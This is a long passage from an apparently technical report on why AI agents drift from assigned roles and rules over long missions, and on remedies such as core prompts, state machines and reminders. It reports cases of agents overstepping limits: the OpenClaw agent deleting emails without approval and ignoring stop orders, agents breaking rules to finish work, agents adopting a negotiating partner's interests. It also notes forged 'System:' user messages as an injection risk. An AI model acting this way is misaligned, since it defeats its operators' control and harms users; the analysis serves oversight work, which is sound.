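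Menon and colleagues followed up the swapped-history experiment by testing newer models in the same simulation. When given a profit goal and pressured to cut emissions, all the newer models kept to the goal for 30 steps apart from minor fluctuations, while GPT-4o mini drifted. The researchers then had each newer model continue a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for ten more steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but struggled to pursue it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently, and only GPT-5.1 did so after a history in which a temporary goal had lasted 32 steps.

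Imitation may not explain all of this, because the new model inherited a portfolio as well as a transcript, and the score counted the old holdings. After the temporary goal, many models put their new money into the right stocks but didn't sell the wrong ones. GPT-5-mini recovered reliably only when the prompt stated that existing holdings were part of the budget it had to use. Most models recovered well in a second simulation, where the agent had to rank emergency patients by whether they had insurance. Menon and colleagues think this was mainly because the task was simpler. Another possible reason is that patients leave the queue, so less of the previous agent's work remains to undo.

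A model's general obedience to its system prompt poorly predicted its resistance to inherited drift. When a user message directly contradicted the system prompt's goal, Qwen3-235B followed the system prompt more often than any other model except GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini, yet it readily inherited drift. An operator who hands a mission from a cheap model to a stronger one at turn 150 therefore can't assume that the stronger model will correct the mistakes in the log.

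Attention patterns offer some further support for the idea that models imitate their own earlier replies. Wan, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Conversational Inertia in Multi-Turn Agents*, found that a model writing a token paid unusually high attention to tokens near the same position in its earlier replies. As the context grew, attention to the model's own replies rose, attention to the system prompt fell, and attention to the user's messages stayed fairly stable.

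Wan and colleagues also tried cutting the history back to the latest round whenever it reached 12 rounds. Compared with keeping the full history, this raised the average score on eight tasks, including mazes and web navigation, from 54.4 to 68.9 for Qwen3-8B and from 64.6 to 71.1 for GPT-4o mini. The scores measure success at the tasks, not adherence to a role. Shortening the history reduces both dilution and imitation, so we can't tell from the improvement which of them had lowered the scores.

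Imitation can also help an agent stay in its role. *Breaking Contextual Inertia* (2026) found that models stuck to their earlier reasoning about as strongly when it was good as when it was bad. A long record of approved convoys should therefore help keep the flood agent within its rules, just as a record of unapproved ones would lead it to break them.

### The pull of the conversation

An agent's history also contains other people's and other agents' words. In *Echoing*, Shekkizhar, Cosentino and colleagues (2025) ran more than 2,500 conversations, mostly between a customer's agent and a seller's agent with different private goals. In one, the customer's agent began to talk like the hotel it was negotiating with and proposed a package itself, which the hotel's agent accepted. Such echoing occurred in 5% to 70% of conversations, depending on the model and the type of business, and typically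 arose after seven or more turns.

Reasoning models echoed in 32.8% of conversations, almost as often as other models (37.7%), and more reasoning effort made no difference. About 93% of conversations ended in a completed deal, so an operator who counted only deals would have missed the problem. Prompts that explicitly stated whose interests the agent represented reduced echoing without eliminating it, while requiring replies in a structured format cut it to 9%.

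Some echoing may be confusion over who said what. Human annotators found no echoing in Luo and Laban's relabelled transcripts, which still contained the partner's words, so those words alone can't have been enough to cause it.

Conversations between models can also settle into stable patterns. In dynamical systems, an attractor is a state or set of states that a system moves towards from many starting points. Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, looked for similar patterns in 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics, with one model assigned to support a statement and the other to oppose it. They embedded each message and subtracted the average embedding for its topic, to separate a model's manner from the subject of the debate.

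When a model debated a copy of itself, the conversations began in a region that all the models shared and ended in one characteristic of that model. These regions also appeared when neither copy had a side to defend, and when the researchers repeated some of the debates with different random seeds. When two different models debated, each usually ended somewhere between its own region and its partner's. The pull on model A from partner B is

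pull = (m − s_A)·(s_B − s_A) / |s_B − s_A|²,

where m is A's final embedding in the debate with B, and s_A and s_B are the final embeddings when each model debates itself. A pull of 0 means that A has not moved towards B's usual endpoint, and a pull of 1 means that it has moved the full distance in that direction. The average was 0.27 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 0.67 for GPT-4.1 nano. Models that debated Haiku also began to comment more on the conversation itself, as Haiku does.

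An agent can change its style without leaving its role, but some models also drifted from the position they were assigned to defend. In questionnaires after each turn, Gemini, GPT and Qwen models tended to move towards neutral answers whichever side they were on. Some GPT models assigned to oppose a statement became more supportive of it, while Grok 4.1 stayed strongly supportive throughout. Debate may exaggerate the effect, since conceding a good argument is often reasonable.

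Twenty turns are also too few to show that these regions are true attractors. Ko and Geiping defined each endpoint by the last message alone, and they call the regions only "attractor-like". The pull explains only part of the movement, because models also shifted sideways by about 0.8 of the distance between the two usual endpoints. The partner therefore influences where a conversation ends, but knowing the partner would not let an operator predict the endpoint precisely.

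The topic of a conversation can itself draw an agent out of its role. Ko and Geiping cite research in which models moved away from their usual assistant character along a direction in their activations called the "Assistant Axis", particularly in conversations that involved self-reflection or vulnerable users. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) suggests that sycophancy may add to drift, because training rewards models for replies that people expect and approve of. Yet most of the newer models in the trading simulation resisted 30 steps of pressure from stakeholders. The topic's effect is probably stronger in open-ended talk than in work with a measurable goal, and stronger for an agent that comforts evacuees than for one that reads truck locations.

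### What each cause predicts about remedies

| Cause | What should help | What should help less |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Repeating the instructions late in the context, increasing attention to them or shortening the history | Correcting old mistakes while the history stays the same length |
| Imitation | Removing or correcting earlier departures, or adding examples of the right conduct | Repeating the instructions while the bad examples remain |
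| Pull of the conversation | Structured messages, clear labels for each speaker, interruptions, or steering the activations back | Cleaning up the agent's own record while the same exchange continues |

Reminders have had some success, but that doesn't show that dilution is what makes agents leave their role. In Dongre and colleagues' customer simulations, two reminders lowered the average divergence by 6% to 12% and raised a judge model's scores by 16% to 27%. But a reminder both places the instructions near the end of the context and interrupts the conversation, and either could account for the improvement. In Ding and colleagues' coding sessions, short, irrelevant exchanges restored part of the usual assistant manner, which dilution can't explain.

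If an agent has behaved well so far, dilution is a reason to shorten its history, provided that the rules are kept, but imitation is a reason to keep the good examples. However, those examples may make it harder for the agent to change course. For example, if the duty officer reverses the order of priority on day four, the history will contain 200 turns of sending medicine first, which the agent should now stop doing.

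## Writing a role and a doctrine in a form the agent can follow

Repeating an instruction, or increasing the model's attention to it, helps only if the instruction specifies what the agent should do. "Act as an experienced relief coordinator" leaves almost every decision open, however often the agent reads it. Operators can represent a doctrine in four main ways.

| Form | What the operator prepares | What the model reads |
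|---|---|---|
| Persona | A short description of a person or office | The description, usually at the start of the context |
| Core prompt and mission order | A fixed text of standing rules and a separate text for each mission | Both texts |
| Training on doctrine | Documents, worked examples and expert ratings | Mainly the task, because the doctrine has already shaped the parameters |
| State machine | Rules in a formal language, or a set of states and the moves between them | The instruction that applies at the current turn |

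### A description of a person or office

Some early evidence on personas comes from wargames, simulated conflicts in which players choose actions for one side. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts with players simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The game was a fictional crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan, with 21 possible actions over two moves. For each simulated team, one model wrote the discussion among six players and then chose the team's actions.

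The researchers varied the president's orders and the descriptions of the players. The orders were to protect US personnel, limit damage to the ships and avoid escalation, with the most important first. Adding them changed every model's choices in the first move but did not make the models more restrained. GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often, and the other two models less often chose to hold fire unless fired upon, perhaps because protecting US personnel came first. The players' ages, genders and careers made no significant difference, and neither did describing every player as a "strict pacifist" or an "aggressive sociopath".

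This doesn't show that an agent ignores its own persona, since a single model spoke for all six players and rarely had them disagree. In *LLM-Driven Personalities for Decision Making in Emergency Simulations* (2026), where each agent had its own personality, the descriptions strongly affected behavior. All the conscientious agents decided to evacuate when the alarm came, but only 20% of the extraverted ones did, and most of the neurotic ones panicked. A trait leaves the model to work out what conduct follows from it, and an operator who writes "extraverted" presumably wants a talkative agent, not one that stays behind in an emergency.

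Describing the conduct itself removes some of that guesswork. *Consistent but Biased* (2026) did this for the chair of a simulated clinical department, writing personas such as an autocratic or a consultative leader as rules of conduct. According to its full title, the personas "trade noise for bias", meaning that the chair's decisions vary less but lean to one side. That helps only if the doctrine calls for the same lean.

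A model's answers to the same prompt can vary considerably. Shrivastava, Hullman and Lamparth (2024), in *Measuring Free-Form Decision-Making Inconsistency of Language Models in Military Crisis Simulations*, had five models write free-form advice in a version of the same wargame. They collected 20 answers to each prompt and scored inconsistency as the average of 1 − B(aᵢ, aⱼ) over all 190 pairs, where B is BERTScore, a measure of similarity that matches the tokens of two texts by their embeddings. In a separate check, replacing words with synonyms gave an average score of 0.08, and changing a text's meaning gave 0.37. All five models scored well above the level expected from rewording alone. Answers still differed when the researchers paraphrased the prompt and removed the randomness from token selection.

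One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73. The first proposed withdrawing a damaged destroyer, and the second proposed spending $200 million on automated defences and allowing non-lethal force. But both also recommended going to the United Nations and talking to the other side, so the score exaggerates the practical difference.

Newer models are still inconsistent. Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, asked eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, to choose among fixed options in nuclear crises. The models chose the same option in all five runs of a prompt in only 43% of cases. In otherwise identical scenarios, they recommended a nuclear threat or strike in 31% of answers when advising North Korea and 10% when advising the United States. Adding sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike changed no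 model's rate by more than about eight percentage points.

Some of that difference may be appropriate, because real states have different nuclear policies. In a small follow-up, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first, although the scenarios did not include it. So the name of an office can bring in a doctrine that the operator never wrote. If the flood agent's prompt calls it a "military logistics commander", it may assume that it can dispatch helicopters, as some commanders can.

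Explicit principles can counter such assumptions. *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) tested eight models in a simulated dispute over Greenland. All eight escalated more when the scenario raised the possibility of US coercion. Prompts that stressed international law and Greenland's right to self-determination brought escalation back near its usual level, at least in English.

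### A core prompt and a mission order

An operator can write such principles into a core prompt that stays the same across missions, and put the goal in a separate mission order. In *Say the Mission, Execute the Swarm*, Iannoli, Sciullo and colleagues (2026) built such an agent to control ten simulated drones through a common web interface called the Web-of-Drones. The core prompt defines the agent's role as coordinator and lists its invariants, the rules that hold in every mission. The agent must check the drones' actual state, keep them a safe distance apart, act only through the approved tools and end each mission safely. A user then describes the mission in ordinary language, for example asking the agent to cover a rectangular area with cameras.

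The harness can also add short corrective prompts when it detects a known failure, such as the agent trying to finish while a drone is still in the air. The researchers wrote these prompts after watching early versions of the agent fail.

Six models attempted each of four missions ten times. GLM 4.7 did best overall. It fully succeeded in every run of the area mission when it had a planning tool, in 90% of runs of an irrigation mission, and in 50% of runs of a formation-flying mission. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 20% of the area runs with the tool. It often reached the right positions but failed to land and disarm all the drones, despite the corrective prompts and the core prompt's rules on ending safely.

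The rule in the irrigation mission was to water the field if average humidity was at most 57% or average temperature was at least 30 °C. GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek V3.2 each collected all the readings in 90% of runs but made the right decision in only 40%. Irrigation was necessary in about half the cases, so an agent that always watered the field would have been right slightly more often. When a rule is a calculation, writing it as a few lines of code is safer than putting it in a prompt.

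The experiments don't show how much the core prompt helped, because Iannoli and colleagues never ran the system without it. Successful area missions also took only minutes, so they provide little evidence about drift over hundreds of turns. The design is still useful because it separates what should stay fixed from what should change. For the flood agent, the core prompt might read:

> **Role.** You plan and dispatch relief supplies by road. You may read and report aircraft status, but you may not book an aircraft or ask anyone else to book one. If road delivery is impossible, tell the duty officer. **Approval.** Dispatch a convoy only while the register shows the duty officer's approval for that convoy. Approval of one convoy never covers another. No deadline overrides this rule. If you cannot get approval, hold the convoy and report the delay. **Priority.** Send medical supplies before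 food, because a shortage of medicine usually becomes dangerous sooner. Use judgement. For example, if a shelter has the medicine it needs but no food, send food. Give your reason when you request approval. **Changes.** Only the duty officer may change these rules or the goal.

The mission order would follow it:

> Supply shelters 1 to 6 by the end of day five. The duty officer is the head of operations until noon on day three, and the deputy head after that.

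The core prompt marks the approval rule as absolute and the priority rule as a matter for judgement. It also describes an acceptable way to fall short of the goal. This matters because Lee and colleagues' agents broke rules they had read when following them meant leaving work unfinished. A change of duty officer affects only the mission order, which comes after the core prompt, so the harness can keep the core prompt's cached keys and values.

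This form fails if the model does not identify when a rule applies or does not follow it. The priority rule also depends on how the model assesses need, which may vary between runs as much as the advice in the wargames did.

### Doctrine in the model's parameters

Training can make a doctrine part of the model, so that the operator has less to put in the prompt. Imanov, Yilmaz and Kulali (2026), in *Strategic Doctrine Language Models (sdLM)*, describe a military planning model with 70 billion parameters. They report training it on material that included 336 NATO, US and allied doctrine publications, then on 2,847 annotated campaign plans, and finally on experts' choices between pairs of plans. During the first stage, they added a penalty for departing from doctrine:

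L = λ‖E_output − E_doctrine‖, with λ = 0.15,

where E_output is an embedding of the model's output and E_doctrine is an embedding of key doctrinal principles. The penalty falls as the two vectors get closer. Like the embedding measure of drift, it can miss a contradiction that shares most of a rule's wording.

The paper's headline figure of 91% doctrine consistency is a precision, meaning the share of the model's positive results that were correct. In one passage, the task is to find contradictions among the doctrine publications. If the figure refers to that task, about 91 of every 100 contradictions the model reported were real. The results section gives 91.2% precision and 87.6% recall (the share of all true cases that the model found) across 12,847 doctrinal statements. It omits who labelled the statements and what counted as a correct answer.

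Elsewhere in the paper, Imanov and colleagues treat the same 91% as a measure of how well the model's plans followed doctrine, up from 84% before training on experts' preferences. But finding a contradiction in a manual is a different task from obeying the manual for 300 turns, which the paper does not test. The reported training figures are also odd, because processing 2.048 trillion tokens from a corpus of 2 billion would imply about 1,000 passes through the same text.

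Doctrine trained into the model's parameters isn't lost when the harness shortens the history, which is an advantage on a long mission. But it is slow to change. Imanov and colleagues describe major updates every 90 days, with extra ones for urgent changes. Operators would also find it hard to check which version of a rule the model had learned.

### A state machine that selects the instruction

A state machine, or automaton, has a set of states and rules for moving between them. If the harness runs one, the software can keep track of the mission's stage and give the model only the instruction for that stage. Rothkopf, Zeng and Santolucito (2025), in *Procedural Adherence and Interpretability Through Neuro-Symbolic Generative Agents*, generate the automaton from formal rules, using a method they first released in 2024. Their agent tells interactive adventure stories, and one of its rules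 is that the player must visit a market before a cave:

¬inCave W inMarket.

Here ¬ means "not", and W ("weak until") means that the left side must hold until the right side becomes true, or forever if it never does. The rules are written in Temporal Stream Logic, a language for describing the order of events. A synthesis program searches for an automaton that satisfies the rules whatever the player does, under stated assumptions. If none exists, the program reports that the rules are unrealizable.

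Suppose a player who has not yet visited a market asks to enter a cave. The turn has four steps:

1. An evaluator model reads the previous passage and answers fixed questions, such as whether the player is in a market.
2. The automaton uses the answers and its current state to select an instruction, in this case to take the player to a market.
3. A generator model receives the player's request, the selected instruction and a summary of the story.
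4. The generator writes the next passage, which the evaluator will read on the following turn.

Rothkopf and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4 on four sets of rules, with 75 games of 20 turns for each set. A single broken rule made the game a failure. With the automaton, between 96% and 98.67% of games succeeded. With the rules only in its prompt, GPT-4 succeeded in 86.6% and 89.33% of games on two of the sets. It succeeded in only 14.67% and 16% on the other two, which also required it to count the player's safe choices.

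The large gap comes mostly from counting errors, which spoiled 101 of the 300 games GPT-4 played without the automaton. An ordinary counter in the harness would have prevented many of them, and GPT-4 is an old model. The gap of seven to nine percentage points on the other two sets better reflects what the automaton adds, though even that depends on how well the researchers wrote the prompts.

The method guarantees only that the automaton selects the right instruction given the evaluator's answers. The evaluator may misjudge a passage, and the generator may fail to follow its instruction. All nine failures with the automaton came from the models' text, such as a cave scene where the story required something else.

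*Behavioral Continuity in Agentic LLMs* describes a 2026 design called EMSA (Engineering Mental Structure API) that applies the idea to an agent's identity. The harness stores the agent's identity, constraints, goals and level of abstraction outside the model, where people can inspect them, and a deterministic state machine controls them. The researchers tested five models on five stress cases. When a user directly attacked the agent's identity, all five ordinary agents abandoned their assigned way of working, while all five EMSA agents kept to it.

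That striking contrast comes from only five agents of each kind. The average score for identity stability rose by only 0.096, so the score must depend on much more than whether the agent gave in. Giving the models a longer context made them less stable. The paper takes this as proof that stability depends on controlling state, not on memory, but five cases are too few to establish that in general.

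### The flood doctrine as formal rules

The approval rule looks like the rule about the market and the cave, so a first attempt might be

¬depart W approved.

This has two faults. Once the officer has approved one convoy, the formula allows every later convoy to leave, which is exactly the drift that a run of eleven approvals might encourage. It also allows a convoy to leave after the officer has withdrawn approval. A better version applies to each convoy c separately and at every moment:

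□(depart(c) → approved(c)),

where □ means "always", → means "only if" in this context, and approved(c) is the current entry in the register. The harness could then run a small state machine for each convoy:

| State | Instruction to the model | What changes the state |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Choose a load and route, then request approval | The request enters the register |
| Waiting | Do not dispatch this convoy; work on others and report any threat to the deadline | The officer approves it, or refuses and returns it to planning |
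| Approved | Dispatch the approved load by the approved route | The convoy leaves, or the officer withdraws approval and returns it to waiting |
| On the road | Track the convoy and record its delivery | The shelter confirms receipt |

The state machine only selects the text the model reads, so a model in the waiting state could still call the dispatch tool unless a gate blocks the call.

Formal rules can also expose a conflict before the mission starts. Suppose the operators require both that no convoy leaves without approval and that all six shelters receive supplies by the end of day five. No automaton can guarantee both, since the officer might never answer. The synthesis program would report the conflict, whereas a model given both rules in a prompt might settle it by dispatching a truck. The operators could fix it by weakening the second rule:

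□(deadline → (allSupplied ∨ reportShortfall)),

where ∨ means "or". The agent can always send a report, so it can always satisfy this version.

The limit on the agent's role is harder to express as a formula. The formula □¬bookAircraft forbids using the booking tool, but not sending an email that asks the air cell for a helicopter. The operators could add a question for an evaluator model, such as "Does this message ask someone to task an aircraft?", but the rule would then depend on how the evaluator interprets each message. For example, "The air cell has a helicopter free and shelter 4 needs insulin" might be a permitted report or an indirect request.

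Medicine before food resists formal statement most. A literal version is

□(sendFood → ¬medicineWaiting),

which would keep food from a hungry shelter as long as one box of bandages remained at the depot. Replacing medicineWaiting with urgentMedicalNeed solves that problem but creates another, because somebody has to decide what is urgent. Three patients who will need insulin tomorrow may or may not outweigh forty people who haven't eaten today. The formula would be exact, but the judgement would have moved into one of its terms. The priority rule therefore belongs in the core prompt, with its reason, and the harness can include it with the instruction for the planning state.

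## Repeating the role during the mission

The harness can resend all or part of the core prompt during the mission, in addition to placing it at the start of the context. The harness's designer has to decide what to repeat, when, and in what type of message.

The harness could repeat the whole core prompt, a single rule ("Convoy 14 has no approval in the register, so hold it") or a general request to reflect ("Remember your role and act in keeping with it"). The general request is short and suits any role, but the model has to work out which rule matters now. Repeating a single rule removes that step, provided the harness picks the right one.

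Repeating the role on a fixed schedule, such as every five turns, needs no monitoring, but the agent may make a decision, such as letting a truck leave, between two reminders. If the harness waits until a monitor detects drift, the agent may already have acted. Reminding the agent just before a decision avoids both problems, but only works for decisions that the software can recognise in advance.

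Chat models read their context as a series of labelled messages. System messages normally come from the operator, and user messages from whoever is talking to the agent. A harness can insert a reminder under either label, anywhere in the context. In *Instruction Duplication as an Inference-Time Control Primitive* (2026), adding a second copy of an instruction raised full compliance from 90.2% to 93.2%, and the end of the context was the best position tested. Accuracy did not change, but the share of cases in which models committed to an answer too early rose from 1.5% to 2.3%.

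### An experiment on timing and content

*Prompting Against Persona Drift*, released by Leins, Haase and colleagues in September 2026, compares these choices in detail. They simulated 1,200 conversations in which a student with ADHD told a friend about the school day. Each conversation had 28 messages, half from each side. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B each played the student in a quarter of the conversations, and DeepSeek always played the friend. The student's persona had a high-intensity and a moderate-intensity version, which differed only in words such as "often" and "sometimes".

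After every four messages, all four models rated the student's latest behaviour from 0 to 3 on each of 18 symptoms. The researchers averaged the four ratings for each symptom and added up the averages, for a score between 0 and 54 at each of seven checkpoints. A falling score meant the student was showing fewer of the assigned symptoms.

On the fixed schedule, the harness sent a message after checkpoints 2, 4 and 6. On the adaptive schedule, it sent one after any checkpoint from 2 to 6 where the score differed from its checkpoint 1 value by about 4.3 points or more. The message was either the full persona description or a two-sentence reminder to reflect the persona in the system prompt.

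In a fifth condition, which used only the adaptive schedule, DeepSeek compared the latest ratings with those at checkpoint 1 and wrote a specific correction of two to four sentences. A control group received no messages. Each message arrived as a user message that began with "System:", and the harness removed it after one reply.

| Condition | Messages sent (median) | Mean score, first to last checkpoint | Reduction in later decline |
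|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 27.5 to 7.6 | – |
| Full persona, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.3 to 13.2 | 35% |
| Reflective reminder, fixed schedule | 3 | 26.9 to 10.9 | 22% |
| Full persona, adaptive schedule | 4 | 26.2 to 12.9 | 38% |
| Reflective reminder, adaptive schedule | 5 | 26.6 to 10.6 | 27% |
| Specific correction, adaptive schedule | 3 | 26.6 to 18.9 | 87% |

The last column covers only the period after checkpoint 2, when the control group lost 2.39 points per checkpoint. All five interventions slowed that loss significantly, but none stopped it. The 87% figure overstates the benefit over a whole conversation, because scores had already fallen steeply before the first message could take effect. From the first checkpoint to the last, the student lost 7.7 points with specific corrections and 19.9 points in the control group.

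Repeating the full persona worked modestly better than the reflective reminder. Across both intensities and both schedules, the score fell 0.28 points less per checkpoint (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.46, p = 0.008), or 1.4 points less by the end. The difference was similar at high intensity (0.30 points, p = 0.08) and moderate intensity (0.27 points, p = 0.13), but neither result was statistically significant. Each of those comparisons used only half the data, so the advantage may well be real, but the study doesn't establish it for either intensity alone.

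The reflective reminder also did not significantly outperform the control for the moderate persona, but the full description did. Leins and colleagues suggest that a general reminder may restore a vivid persona but not a subtle one. Such a reminder may therefore also be inadequate for rules such as "medical supplies before food", which call for judgement and rarely show in an agent's manner.

Adaptive timing had no significant overall advantage over the fixed schedule. It didn't save messages either, because the student crossed the threshold so often. It also required 28 ratings by judge models for every 14 replies from the student. A better threshold might make adaptive timing worthwhile.

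The effect of each message faded quickly. On the fixed schedule, the mean score fell by about five points between checkpoints with no message between them, but changed by less than a point when there was one. Part of this difference comes from the steep decline at the start, before the first message. In separate runs, sending five messages instead of three raised the final score only from 10.9 to 12.2 for the reflective reminder and from 13.2 to 13.6 for the full persona.

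DeepSeek wrote the specific corrections from ratings of the same 18 symptoms that determined the final score, so that score may overstate how well they worked. In addition, the target was the student's behaviour at checkpoint 1, whether or not it matched the persona. Like the embedding score, a monitor built this way for the flood agent would count justified adaptation as drift.

### OPENDEV's reminders

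Bui's coding agent, called OPENDEV, sends reminders in response to events. Bui found that in sessions of more than 15 tool calls, agents began to neglect instructions in the system prompt, for example by no longer running tests after editing code. Repeating the whole prompt would have spent tokens on rules the agent did not need at that moment. OPENDEV instead works as follows:

1. After the tools have run, and before the next call to the model, eight detectors examine the state of the session. One looks for an agent that declares its work complete while its to-do list has unfinished items. Others look for a failed tool call with no retry, five or more file reads in a row, or another attempt at an action that the user has refused.
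2. If a detector finds a match, the harness looks up the corresponding template in a text file and fills in the details, such as the number of unfinished items and their names.
3. The harness checks how often it has already sent that reminder. It sends the one about unfinished items at most twice and those about errors at most three times. Some reminders it sends only once.
4. It adds the reminder to the end of the context as a user message, so that it is the last thing the model reads before its next decision.
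5. If the agent still doesn't respond after the last permitted reminder, the harness accepts the agent's decision and moves on.

Bui reports "noticeably higher compliance rates" for reminders in user messages than in system messages. Bui's explanation is that a model treats another system message as background, but a user message as something that has just happened and needs a response. Bui cites only "early experiments" and gives no compliance rates, number of runs or list of models. Bui also describes the error reminders as user messages in one passage and as system messages in another, so it's unclear what the experiments compared. The claim is a developer's observation that other developers could easily test.

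Putting reminders in the user slot also creates a security risk. If the flood agent learns from its context that a user message beginning with "System:" carries the operator's authority, a shelter manager can write one too. The harness should therefore remove such labels from incoming messages. Reminders should also only restate existing rules, as OPENDEV's do, so that an apparent reminder that changes a rule is suspicious.

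Better measurements exist for reminders that respond to a breach. In *We Are What We Repeatedly Do*, Robinette, Hard and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that a program can check, such as answering in bullet points or never using a certain word. In the test conversations, all the model's earlier replies followed the instruction except one, which the researchers planted five turns before the final question. Whenever the model broke the instruction after that, the software repeated the instruction in the next user message, adding about 30 tokens.

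In conversations of 50 turns, the reminder raised Gemma2 27B's compliance on the final question from 32% to 76%. At ten turns, the model complied in 74% of cases without the reminder, which added only five percentage points. Gemma 7B's compliance at 50 turns rose only from 58% to 61%. Both models are old by late 2026, and the researchers put the original instruction in a user message, not a system prompt.

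### What repetition costs

Suppose the flood agent's full role takes 1,500 tokens and the harness repeats it every five turns of a 300-turn mission. The repetitions contain

(300 / 5) × 1,500 = 90,000 tokens.

A 40-token reminder at 30 decision points contains

30 × 40 = 1,200 tokens,

which is 75 times less. Forty tokens are enough for "Convoy 14 has no approval in the register. If approval does not arrive, hold the convoy and report the delay to the duty officer."

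Those totals count each message once. If the harness leaves the messages in the context, the model reads them again on every later call. With one call per turn, the copy sent at turn 5k is present for 301 − 5k calls, so the total for all 60 copies is

1,500 × Σ(301 − 5k) = 1,500 × 8,910 ≈ 13.4 million tokens read,

where k runs from 1 to 60. For short reminders sent every ten turns, the total is 40 × 4,380, or about 175,000.

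With the KV cache, the software doesn't have to recompute most of this, but the copies still take up room. If the rest of the context were 100,000 tokens, 90,000 tokens of repeated role would fill nearly half the context. The harness would have to compact the history sooner, and the summary might omit the rules unless the harness pins them so they survive compaction. Removing each copy after one reply, as Leins and colleagues did, avoids the build-up, but the software then has to recompute the cached entries for whatever followed the deleted copy, usually a single reply and a tool result.

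Deciding when to send a reminder can take far more computation than the reminder itself. In *Remember When It Matters* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a second model, Claude Opus 4.6, followed an agent's work and kept a store of facts, requirements and failed attempts. At every step, it read the last eight messages and decided whether to send a reminder. In one customer-service task, a passenger claimed to have Gold status, but the airline's records showed an ordinary member. The agent paid compensation on the passenger's word when it had no reminders. In the run with reminders, the second model told it to rely on verified records. A simple detector that checks the convoy register would need much less computation, but it could not have caught this kind of false claim.

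Selective reminders worked about as well overall as a reminder at every step. As the agent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 55.0% of 278 customer-service tasks without reminders, 61.2% with selective reminders and 61.5% with a reminder at every step. Selective reminders did better on the 50 airline tasks, with 78% success against 72%, but that is a difference of only three tasks.

### When reminders fail or do harm

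A model may not act on a reminder. *OPRD* (Luo, Lai and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3.5-4B, a small coding model, corrected or avoided the error described in a reminder in only 45.8% of cases. Further training on coding raised the rate to 49.3%, and training on following reminders raised it to 77.1%. For the original model, reminders during the task increased the share of coding problems solved from 36.6% to 39.2%. Larger models probably comply more often.

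Repetition also works less well when the model's earlier replies have not followed the instruction, as the imitation account predicts. Robinette and colleagues compared giving an instruction once with giving it in every user message. Whether the model's previous replies had followed the instruction mattered more than how often they gave it. Repetition also does little to stop an agent that knowingly overrides a rule.

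Some reminders made compliance worse. Robinette and colleagues also tried a longer message that explained the breach, gave a corrected reply and restated the instruction. In ten-turn conversations, it cut Gemma 7B's compliance with security and alignment rules from 60.7% to 44.0%, and the loss persisted at 25 and 50 turns. Most of these rules banned particular words, and the researchers think that repeated exposure to those words taught the model to use them. The same message slightly improved compliance in the larger Gemma2 27B, so the harm may be limited to weak models.

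A related experiment supports their explanation. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, gave six small models (at most 1.7 billion parameters) a record of a tool call that had just failed. The probability that a model chose the failed call from four options rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 afterwards, mostly because the call's text was now in the context. Telling the models not to repeat the call made them slightly more likely to repeat it. Replacing the call's exact text with a description of the failure removed 76% of the effect. A reminder for the flood agent should therefore state what to do ("Report any need for air transport to the duty officer") and avoid quoting the command that books a helicopter.

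Too many reminders can also distract the agent. Before Bui limited their number, some of OPENDEV's reminders appeared on every turn, and the agent got stuck responding to them. In Wu and colleagues' tests, reminders written without the store of facts lowered success on airline tasks from 68% to 62%, but raised it on telecoms tasks from 55% to 67%. When an untrained Qwen3.5-27B wrote the reminders, the number of terminal tasks solved fell from 56 to 54. These losses are small enough to be chance, but some reminders in the transcripts could have caused harm by presenting a guess as fact or raising needless concerns that led to extra checks.

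A short, accurate reminder seems to do little damage when the agent doesn't need it. *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) tested Qwen3-14B with a one-line safety reminder in 32 harmless situations. The model still made a tool call in all of them and chose the intended function in 94%.

Reminders also go out of date. Luo and colleagues warn that advice about one tool result can become irrelevant or conflict with later events, so in their training method it applies only to the next decision. Standing rules can expire too. Suppose the repeated text names the head of operations as the duty officer, and the deputy takes over at noon on day three, around turn 150. If the harness has kept every copy, the context contains 30 copies of the old name. If nobody updates the template, it will add 30 more by the end of the mission, and the agent may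 keep asking the wrong person for approval.

The harness can avoid this by keeping one current version of the rules, generating every reminder from it, and deleting earlier copies when a rule changes. It could also derive each turn's directive from the tracked state of the mission. For the handover, it should also send one explicit notice ("The deputy head now approves convoys; the head no longer does"), because the agent's own messages from the first three days will still contain the old name.

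## Keeping rules when the history is summarised

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on safety and alignment at Meta, asked an AI agent called OpenClaw to suggest which emails in her inbox to delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. The agent began deleting emails without waiting for her approval. The same routine had worked for weeks in a test inbox, Goldman reported in *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (2026), but Yue's real inbox was much larger. In posts that Willison (2026) reproduced, she wrote that the inbox's size had triggered compaction, during which the agent lost her original instruction.

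Compaction could explain why the agent started deleting, but not why it continued after Yue told it several times to stop. In *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, Windows Central quoted her saying she had earlier removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find and might have missed one. The case rests on one user's account, but researchers have since reproduced the main failure in controlled experiments.

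### What happens during compaction

Suppose the flood agent's system prompt did not contain the approval rule, and the duty officer gave it in a message at turn 40: "From now on, no convoy leaves without my approval." Compaction would then work as follows:

1. The context reaches the harness's size threshold. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, put the usual threshold at 90% to 95% of the most text the model can read.
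2. The harness asks the model to summarise the work so far. The prompt in *RECAP* (2026), for example, requests a handoff summary that covers progress, constraints and next steps.
3. The harness removes the old messages and builds a new context from the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. Some harnesses also keep the original task or the last few turns.
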